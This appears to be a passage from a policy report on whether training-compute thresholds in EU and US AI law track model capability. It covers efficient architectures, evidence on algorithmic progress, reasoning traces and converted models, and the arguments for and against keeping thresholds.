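Very few attention heads seem to be responsible for retrieval. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that disabling about 1% of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, a small transformer, made it fail at finding a single fact hidden in a long text. Disabling the same number at random did far less harm. The important heads were scattered across the model, so a developer who keeps or replaces whole layers can't isolate them.

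*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) applied this idea to a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, keeping the 20 attention heads most important for retrieval and replacing the other 492 with state-space heads. In the hybrid, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of the 492 state-space heads.

This concentration makes recall easy both to restore and to damage. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes how further training on step-by-step reasoning can break a hybrid's long-range recall. Two hybrids with the same architecture, pre-training compute and loss could then differ in recall because their developers trained them differently after pre-training.

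### Long tasks and a threshold on loss

Regulators worry about models that can work alone for hours, for example to find weaknesses in software. This work depends on recalling exact details from much earlier, such as instructions, file names and error messages. Arora and colleagues give writing code with custom variable and function names as an example of a task that needs recall. Long autonomous work also involves state tracking, because the model changes the files it is working on. A pure linear-time model could match a transformer's loss and still fail at this kind of work.

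An agent built on a recurrent model might also manage quite well, because it can search its files and reread passages, so it has less need to keep everything in memory. Jelassi and colleagues note that people remember very little word for word but can translate whole novels if they can look back at the text. If the agent rereads with a question in mind, the question comes before the text, which is the order that suits recurrent models. The experiments above tested single answers to a given text, not agents with tools, so they show a difference in ability but don't measure its effect on long autonomous work.

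A legal threshold based on loss would correct for a compute multiplier, since it would treat models the same if they predict text equally well, however many operations they needed. But it would rank the larger Mamba above the 360-million-parameter transformer, even though the transformer extracts information from documents much better. The threshold would be more reliable for hybrids with enough self-attention, because their recall is close to a transformer's.

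The choice of test text would matter as well. On the text that Arora and colleagues used, where about 7% of tokens depended on recall, the transformer and Mamba of equal size differed in loss by 0.03. If half the tokens had depended on recall, and each model's loss on each kind of token had stayed the same, the difference would have been about 0.07. By choosing the text, a regulator would therefore also decide how much recall counts towards the threshold.

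## What released models show about compute and capability

Released language models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. The relationship is strong enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^23 operations from one trained with 10^26, but too loose to rank models close to a legal threshold. Two models released twelve weeks apart in 2025 reached similar scores despite a roughly hundredfold difference in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 although it probably took fewer operations to train. Replacing self-attention with a design that needs less compute can explain only a small part of such gaps.

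### Predicting scores from compute

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested how well training compute predicts benchmark scores, using 38 models with public scores on six benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute to the older models and used it to predict the scores of the newer ones. The typical error (root mean square) was 10.2 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for predictions from release date alone.

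For the leading models, which matter most to a regulator, compute predicted scores only slightly better than the release date did, with an error of 11.9 points compared with 12.5. The researchers then tried predicting a single number that summarises a model's results across benchmarks, and estimating the individual score from that. With this extra step, the release date did better than compute, with an error of 8.2 points compared with 10.5. A date contains no information about a model's size, but it reflects improving methods as well as growing training runs. These errors are uncertain because there are few leading models.

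Pimpale and colleagues also report a more impressive result for leading models, where a straight line relating the summary number to the logarithm of compute accounted for over 91% of the variation. This close fit partly reflects how the models were chosen. A model counted as leading only if no model with less compute scored higher, so scores in this group can never fall as compute rises. The line shows the best that developers have achieved with a given amount of compute, and an ordinary model may be well below it.

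Pimpale and colleagues estimated each model's loss from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, then calculated the fewest operations that could have reached that loss. They used this figure instead of the raw operation count because over-training a small model lowers the loss less than using the same operations to train a larger one. The law counts the operations actually performed, which they consider less comparable between models.

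Erben and colleagues say that compute has a weak but usable correlation with performance averaged over many tasks, but is an unreliable predictor of performance on any one task. They rely partly on David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the overall score from compute but not the scores on individual tasks.

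Scores on a single benchmark also depend on how the testers set up the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools, and 62.2% with the best public setup known to use the model.

### Capability on a single scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because old models fail nearly every question and new ones answer nearly all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale by fitting the formula

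score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models without using any information about compute or dates. GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting at 2.65. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

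Ho and colleagues then compared capability with training compute and found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b covers everything else, including data, training methods and architecture. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three Meta families, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each trained with a single recipe to hold b constant. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

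Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. A threefold difference in compute changes b by only 0.18, so better methods make up for it in about seven and a half months. A regulator comparing models trained with 6 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations would need to know when and how well each developer trained its model.

Doubling compute can raise a benchmark score by less than the typical error in predicting that score. If α is 1, the value the researchers fixed for the common-sense test WinoGrande, doubling compute raises a score of 50% by about 3 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues found typical prediction errors three to four times that size. A benchmark with a steeper curve would show a larger gain.

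High correlations in this field often come from comparing very different models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.90 (range 0.46 to 0.96) between individual benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure is higher because the index includes those same benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that the result depends on which models were tested, because general capability is strongly correlated with compute and release date. A sample that runs from small, old models to large, new ones will make compute look like a very good predictor, even if compute can't distinguish between two models near the threshold.

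The newest models are also the hardest to include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures for closed models are much scarcer, especially for recent ones. Pimpale and colleagues had the same problem, so they used release dates instead of compute for their forecasts.

### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

Ho and colleagues' formula also gives a rate of progress. If b rises by 0.297 in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Their estimates range from 1 to 50, depending on which family of models is used to estimate k. An earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found a factor of about 3 a year for pre-training from 2012 to 2023.

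The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher studied models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The last column of the table shows how many training operations a developer would need to match a model trained with 10^25 operations a year earlier.

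| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | leading models, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Scher, median | catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Scher, weighted mean | catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 57-fold | 1.8 × 10^23 |

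The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Scher measured how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because once a leading company has shown that something is possible, others know to try it, may learn how the company did it, and can train their own models to imitate its model's answers, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, because the stronger model's compute does not appear in the distilled model's total. Scher included them, because developers who want to catch up will use whatever help existing models provide.

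The 2024 study considered only pre-training. Scher's capability scores include the gains from post-training, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for post-training. He thinks this makes little difference for most of the models in his data, which probably used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training as for pre-training.

Single models can also strongly affect Scher's results. He took 13 levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and at each level drew a line through the models that successively set a new record for low compute. The compute needed fell only 2-fold a year at one level and about 30,000-fold at another. The first model in the second series was xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that the field did not make a tenfold improvement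 in that week.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overestimated progress, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, to have seen the questions in training, or to reason at length before answering. Scher and the commenter agreed that 3-fold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

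The 6-fold estimate depends on k, which was determined from only twelve models. k was 0.20 in the Llama 2 family, which implies a yearly fall of 4-fold, and 0.12 in the Llama 3.1 family, which implies 20-fold. A lower k means that compute helps less, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the 20-fold figure but couldn't find a reason to drop it. In an appendix, they tried much the same method as Scher's and got a median of about 10-fold, with a range from 2 to 400. They considered this result less reliable than their main one.

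*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the compute required halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is the 2024 study's own result, another is based on the price of running models, and the third is an informal guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

All these rates depend on the assumption that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the comparison of LSTMs and transformers casts doubt on it. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the study's estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold progress a year including post-training,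 with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

Even the low estimates matter for a fixed threshold. Scher cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. He predicted that within a year a developer would match its score on the Artificial Analysis index with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, not far above the European Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. His 80% range ran from a tenth of that figure to ten times as much. The prediction is harder to check because Artificial Analysis changes the make-up of its index over time, as Scher expected.

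### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had taken about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though the exact totals are unknown.

Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods. Most developers had been using about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024, training models to reason at length let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company could match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large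 as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, experiments and training data, and its competitors were catching up.

GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. If k is 0.168, closing that gap with compute alone would take about 28 times as many operations.

GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected from its compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted benchmark scores to compute for eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released over eight months. Extending the trend to GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, gave a score that the model matched or beat. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute should add 0.39, and GPT-4.5 gained 0.49 over GPT-4. Compute was a good guide to capability until OpenAI, which had mainly been making its models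 bigger, changed the training method.

A model with a higher average score can also be worse at a particular skill. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scores 1.97 on the same scale, slightly below GPT-4.5. But in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 the worse of the two at coding.

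The reversal could affect which models the law covers. According to a reader's estimate in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times the pre-training compute of models trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 operations. If GPT-5 took a tenth of that, it would be above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American one of 10^26. The American laws would then cover GPT-4.5, the weaker model, but not GPT-5. Both the estimate and the tenfold reduction are guesses, and only OpenAI knows the real totals.

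Epoch AI sees GPT-5 as part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute for the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the larger runs but did not clearly beat its competitors. Training compute would therefore have been an unreliable way to identify the most advanced models of that period. Epoch AI expected the pause in the growth of leading models' compute to be short, because developers were increasing post-training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

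### Released models with cheaper attention

Released models with hybrid architectures or sparse attention can be compared only roughly with ordinary transformers, because few have both a public compute estimate and a score on a common scale. Where only the number of active parameters is available, the table shows how many training tokens would bring the model to 10^25 operations under the 6ND formula. For comparison, Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

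| Model | Design | Estimated training operations | Side of 10^25 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 2025 | sparse attention | 3.8 × 10^24 | below | 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| MiniMax-M1, 2025 | hybrid | would need 36 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 | probably below | no score in these studies |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, 2025 | hybrid | would need over 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 | below | no score in these studies |
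| Olmo Hybrid, 2026 | hybrid | 2.5 × 10^23 | below | matched the Olmo 3 transformer on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, 2025 | transformer | 3 × 10^24 | below | no score in these studies |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | transformer | 3 × 10^24 | below | no score in these studies |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | not disclosed | 3 to 6 × 10^26, unofficial | above | 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues |
| GPT-5, 2025 | not disclosed | probably less than GPT-4.5 | unknown | 2.65 on the same scale |

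None of the hybrid or sparse-attention models in the table is likely to have crossed the European threshold, but the same is true of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which use full self-attention. All the models in the table with known designs come from developers who publish their weights, and these developers have mostly worked with smaller budgets than OpenAI. The table therefore can't show whether their choice of attention kept the operation count low.

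The most striking comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and xAI's Grok 4, which also scored at least 65 on the index when it came out in July 2025. In Scher's wider data set, which includes less certain compute estimates, the line for that level falls by 9.3 powers of ten a year, or a factor of roughly a hundred over the 82 days between the two releases. Sparse attention may not explain this drop, because xAI has not disclosed Grok 4's design and many observers think the company used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

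Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took about a tenth as many operations to train, and was more capable. Both use self-attention throughout. One company can therefore cut training compute tenfold in less than a year without losing capability or using linear-time layers, although the newer model does use a mixture of experts. The newer model also writes much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run.

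### How much architecture could explain

Statistics on released models can't isolate the effect of architecture. If a hybrid needed half the compute of a transformer for the same capability, then with k at 0.168, switching to the hybrid would add 0.12 to a model's capability. Ordinary improvements in data and methods add that much in under five months. A hybrid released five months after a comparable transformer would therefore look twice as efficient even if its architecture made no difference.

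Correcting for release dates wouldn't solve the problem, because developers differ in skill and change many things at once. A company that adopts a new kind of attention usually has new training text and a new post-training recipe too. Companies also tend not to release models that disappoint them, so the failures of a new design are missing from the data.

Better data may be the largest of these influences. Epoch AI points out that tenfold yearly progress would have produced a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different. It cites arguments by Beren Millidge that developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered and often artificial text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Suppliers of such data now earn large sums, and Surge AI alone had revenue of over a billion dollars.

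Distillation can have an even larger effect on a single model. DistilBERT, an early example, was trained to imitate the larger BERT and kept 97% of its capability with about 3% of the training compute. A developer who combined distillation with a linear-time design could report a thirtyfold reduction in training compute, even though nearly all of it came from distillation. Public information often doesn't show which models are distilled, so researchers can't reliably exclude them.

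Benchmarks may also fail to measure abilities that are weaker in an architecture that uses less compute. Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A linear-time model that can't retrieve details from long documents could score well on such tests and look more efficient than it would be in practice.

The controlled experiments give a rough upper estimate of architecture's share of a hundredfold gap. On a logarithmic scale, their typical multipliers of 1.2 to 2 would account for 4% to 15% of the gap, and the highest, 2.6, for about a fifth. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a one-time switch of architecture with a typical multiplier would account for 5% to 19% of two years' progress on the same scale.

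These shares would be larger if the multiplier grew with compute, and they cover only how a model combines information from different tokens. Mixture-of-experts designs add a separate gain. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that these designs account for a factor of about two in the 100- to 200-fold difference in compute between GPT-4.5 and models like Kimi K2.

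## What is added after pre-training: long reasoning, inference and converted models

Developers pre-train mostly on short sequences, which keeps the attention term small. After pre-training, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning for a single problem, and at that length a transformer needs many more operations than a linear-time model. European law counts these operations during training but not when people use the finished model. A developer can also convert a trained transformer into a linear-time model for well under 1% of the original compute. The converted model's counted training compute then depends almost entirely on whether the law includes the original model's operations.

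### Whether reasoning traces count as training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning about a problem, called a trace, and gives an answer. A program or another model scores the answer, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring reasoning more likely. Generating a trace takes only forward passes, or about 2N operations per token, while learning from it takes the usual 6N. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every trace. If the developer trains on only one in ten, generation takes 20N operations for every 6N of learning, or 77% of the total.

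The European Commission (2025) doesn't mention reasoning traces in its guidelines, but its rules almost certainly cover them, because a trace is training data written by the model itself. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in cumulative training compute, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, including discarded samples.

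This broad count applies to the threshold of 10^25 operations. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. It is debatable whether generating a trace does so. Erben and colleagues would include it, since they count producing training material tailored to the model's current state. The American state laws count reinforcement learning, so the natural reading is that they also count generating traces.

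Until recently, post-training was too small for this to matter much. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations for the supervised fine-tuning of its largest Llama 3 model, about 1% of the pre-training compute. By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had devoted about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 to post-training. Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier. The figure is now dated, and most developers don't publish how they divide compute between stages, so we can't assume it holds for current models.

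A compute threshold also gives every operation the same weight, even though an operation in post-training can improve a particular skill much more than one in pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training, using about 2% of the original compute, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45% to 68%. This is a single benchmark, and they note that small models seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of reasoning.

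### How the cost grows with the length of a trace

For a transformer that generates a trace of T tokens and learns from it once, the attention term gives a total of

operations per trace = 8 × N × T + 8 × layers × width × T².

This formula uses the halved attention term and ignores the length of the problem. For a linear-time model, compute is only the first part of the formula, plus a small fixed amount per token for the model's memory. The table applies the formula to the 70-billion-parameter model shape used earlier, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

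| Length of trace, in tokens | Transformer, operations | Linear-time model, operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 5.8 × 10^14 | 5.7 × 10^14 | 1.01 |
| 8,192 | 4.9 × 10^15 | 4.6 × 10^15 | 1.08 |
| 32,768 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.31 |
| 131,072 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 7.3 × 10^16 | 2.23 |

Lengthening the trace from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, a factor of 16, multiplies the linear-time model's operations by 16 and the transformer's by 33.

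Suppose a developer pre-trains each model on 15 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192, then uses 25 million traces of 131,072 tokens for reinforcement learning. The transformer would use 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 4.1 × 10^24 for the traces, or about 1.1 × 10^25 in total, which is above the European threshold. The linear-time model would use 8.1 × 10^24 in total, and a hybrid with self-attention in one layer of eight would use about 8.5 × 10^24, both below the threshold.

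This would be a very large reinforcement learning programme, with more than a fifth as many tokens as pre-training. If the traces were only 8,192 tokens long, they would add less than 2% to the transformer's total compute. The comparison also covers only compute, and a linear-time model that loses details from the start of a long trace may learn less from it.

### Reasoning at the time of use

More computation during inference, when people use the finished model, can also improve results because the model can reason for longer or make several attempts at a problem. Training thresholds exclude this computation. Recital 111 covers only activities before deployment, and Erben and colleagues consider inference outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers because mostly others use these techniques. They would still count the same techniques within a training run. The computation used to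 generate a reasoning trace therefore counts if the developer trains on the trace but not if a customer only reads it, although the operations are the same.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's non-statutory code, none of which attaches an obligation to inference. The American state laws, which the review does not cover, also define frontier models by training operations. Ansari suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability needing 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model samples or reasons enough when it is used.

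Linear-time models are well suited to long reasoning because they generate text quickly. Beck and colleagues timed xLSTMs and transformers on a single chip, with one prompt at a time. For short prompts, both took about the same time to produce the first token. For 16,000-token prompts, xLSTM took 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. The time for each later token increased with prompt length for the transformer but stayed constant for xLSTM. At 16,000 tokens, even the largest xLSTM generated text faster than the smallest transformer.

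Beck and colleagues explain these results with two estimates of running time:

time for arithmetic = operations / effective operations per second + constant

time for memory = bytes moved / effective bytes per second + constant

A chip's speed depends on whichever takes longer, moving data or calculating. When a model generates one token at a time, moving data often takes longer. At each step, a transformer has to read the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, while xLSTM reads a memory of fixed size.

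These tests did not use companies' optimised production software, which might narrow the gap. But *M1* (2025) reports that a reasoning model combining Mamba with self-attention generated text more than three times as fast as similar-sized transformers with such software, particularly when serving many requests at once.

Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Slow, Fast*, tested whether this speed can make up for a weaker model. They converted Meta's Llama 3.2 transformers, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, into pure Mamba models and hybrids, then had all of them attempt mathematics problems many times. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the coverage after k attempts is

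coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A transformer that solves a problem 30% of the time has a coverage, or chance of at least one correct answer, of 30% after one attempt. A converted model that succeeds only 25% of the time but makes five attempts in the same period reaches 76%. These probabilities are invented, but a fivefold speed difference is realistic for large batches. The 3-billion-parameter Llama took 58.8 seconds to produce 512 answers of 512 tokens each, and the hybrid took 11.6 seconds. For most time limits, the converted models had better coverage than the originals, and they reached the same quality 2.5 times as fast. Coverage is most useful in areas such as programming, where software can identify the correct answer, but the converted models also did better when the researchers took the most common answer.

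The converted models did better per second but worse per operation. With prompts and answers of 512 tokens, attention adds only about 4% to the operations of a 3-billion-parameter transformer, so each attempt takes nearly the same number of operations in either design. For the same number of attempts, the converted models had lower coverage. Attention could change the per-operation result only if the reasoning were much longer.

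Providers who estimate compute from chip-hours may also overstate the number of operations used in reinforcement learning. If chips spend much of their time waiting for data while generating traces, their utilisation is lower than in pre-training, so applying the pre-training utilisation to both stages gives too high a total.

### Converting a trained transformer

The conversion by Paliotta and colleagues shows that changing a model's architecture can take very little computation. An attention layer has tables of weights that produce its queries, keys, values and output, and a Mamba layer has tables with corresponding functions. To build the hybrids, the researchers copied each attention table into its Mamba counterpart, kept the feed-forward blocks unchanged and left self-attention in about a quarter of the layers. The only new parameters control how strongly each token updates the Mamba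 layer's memory and how quickly that memory fades.

They then trained the whole model by distillation. Both models processed the same text, and training reduced the difference between their predictions:

difference = Σ p(student) × ln[p(student) / p(teacher)],

where the teacher is the original transformer, the student is the converted model, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The difference is zero when the predictions are identical. For the pure Mamba models, the researchers first trained each layer separately to match the corresponding layer of the original.

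Each conversion used 8 billion tokens. The student takes about 6N operations per token and the teacher, which only makes predictions, about 2N. For 3 billion parameters, this comes to

8 × (3 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) = 1.9 × 10^20.

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines lists a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Converting a model of that size with 8 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or about 0.3% of the original compute.

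The converted models retained some of the original models' abilities better than others. At first, they were less accurate than the original Llamas on single attempts at mathematics problems, but further fine-tuning on mathematics text made the hybrids more accurate than the Llamas. Replacing the mathematics text in the last stage of conversion with general instructions lowered the smaller pure Mamba model's score on a mathematics test by more than 10 percentage points but raised its score on the MMLU exam by more than 5. These are small models, and the tests did not measure recall from long documents, where a fixed-size memory is weakest.

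### How the law attributes inherited operations

If a company converts its own transformer, the original's operations count toward the converted model's total. The Commission treats a model as the same one throughout its development by the provider, starting with the large pre-training run. It also requires providers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build into a model. A 70-billion-parameter transformer with a total of 6.8 × 10^24 operations would have almost the same total after conversion, since the 8 billion tokens used to convert it add less than 0.1%. California's law adds the compute for later material modifications to that of the original training run, so a developer who converts its own model should get the same result there.

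Distillation without copied weights gives a different total because providers need not include the compute used to train the teacher. In the conversion by Paliotta and colleagues, the same transformer supplies the weights and acts as the teacher. The Commission doesn't address this combination, but the most consistent reading is that the transformer's training compute counts because its weights are still in use.

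The proposal by Erben and colleagues differs from the Commission's rules on some of these points:

| Computation | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating traces for reinforcement learning | counts, under the general rule | counts |
| Generating other non-public training data | counts, including discarded samples | mostly left out |
| Training a separate model to score answers | need not count | counts only if the two models train each other |
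| Running the teacher during distillation | counts, under the general rule | counts |
| Training the teacher | need not count | left out if the teacher doesn't change |
| Training weights that the new model reuses | counts | counts; if several models are combined, usually only the largest total |
| Running the finished model for users | does not count | left out |

Under the Commission's test, a company that converts another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for an original with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for one without.

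For a model that keeps the same size and similar sequence lengths, the criterion amounts to a comparison of tokens:

(6 × N × D_new) / (6 × N × D_original) = D_new / D_original.

A company modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the one-third threshold after training it on another 5 trillion. The conversion used 8 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the original amount, or 0.07% of the compute when the teacher's operations are included. The company that carried out the conversion would therefore not become a provider under this criterion.

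The Commission chose a relative measure to avoid discouraging companies from modifying small models. It expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly. But a conversion using less than a hundredth of the threshold compute can replace most of a model's attention layers, make it several times faster and weaken its recall. The Commission could still find such a change significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each case needs its own assessment and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

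A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has limited duties. Its documentation need only cover the modification, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must meet the additional obligations for models with systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at present, and may change its approach as companies use more compute for modifications.

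Context length can also affect this criterion. If the original 70-billion-parameter transformer had trained throughout on sequences of 131,072 tokens, its training would have taken 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is 4.7 × 10^24. A company that continued training it as a transformer at the same length would reach that threshold after 5 trillion tokens. A company that first converted it into a linear-time model would reach the threshold after about 11 trillion.

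## What the threshold gets wrong, and the case for keeping it

A compute threshold can miss a capable model trained with few operations, and it can cover a weaker model trained with many. Both errors occur together when one architecture needs less compute than another to reach the same capability. Defenders of thresholds accept this but argue that a rough measure is good enough for deciding which models to examine. Their argument works well for weak models above the threshold but much less well for capable models below it.

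### How one multiplier causes both errors

Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as a transformer to reach the same capability, a saving near the top of the range that most controlled experiments have found. One developer trains a transformer with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and European law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. A competitor uses the new design to train an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10^25 operations and avoids the presumption. A third developer trains a transformer with 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The third developer has to notify the Commission and the competitor doesn't, even though the competitor's model is more capable.

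Under these assumptions, any model of the new design trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations falls below the threshold but matches the capability of a transformer above it. A factor of two is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Different aims explain part of that gap. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) placed the most advanced models of July 2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The European threshold therefore covered models at the frontier, while the American one was meant for models beyond it.

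*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26. If the other 84 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 25 would have used less than 2 × 10^25 operations. Those 25 models, about 15% of the total, would have fallen below the European threshold of 10^25 if every developer had used the design that needs half the compute. Raising the threshold to the American level of 10^26 would put about half of the 165 models below it.

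A twofold multiplier is small compared with the imprecision in how legislators choose a threshold, but it matters a lot to two competitors on either side of that threshold.

Weaker models can also exceed the threshold for reasons unrelated to new architectures. The main reason is age, because a model that was among the best in 2023 still has the same operation count after newer models overtake it. Another reason is language coverage. Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a model needs more compute for each language it covers, so a single threshold may penalise developers who try to serve many languages.

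### The critics' case

Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper for policymakers, includes much of her argument. Cohere has a commercial interest in how these laws turn out, but the arguments can be judged separately.

Hooker argues that a new architecture can change the relationship between compute and performance so much that any threshold becomes irrelevant. Convolutional networks did this for image recognition in 2012, and transformers later did it for language. She expects it to happen again because today's networks learn inefficiently. Developers train them to minimise average error and show them every example about equally often, so rare cases take a great deal of compute to learn, and much of the benefit of a larger model comes from learning them.

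The transformer's advantage in compute efficiency over the LSTM, which may have reached several hundredfold at 2023 compute budgets, shows that a new architecture can greatly change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Linear-time models and hybrids have not produced a comparable gain so far, so Hooker's argument is strongest as a warning about a future architecture.

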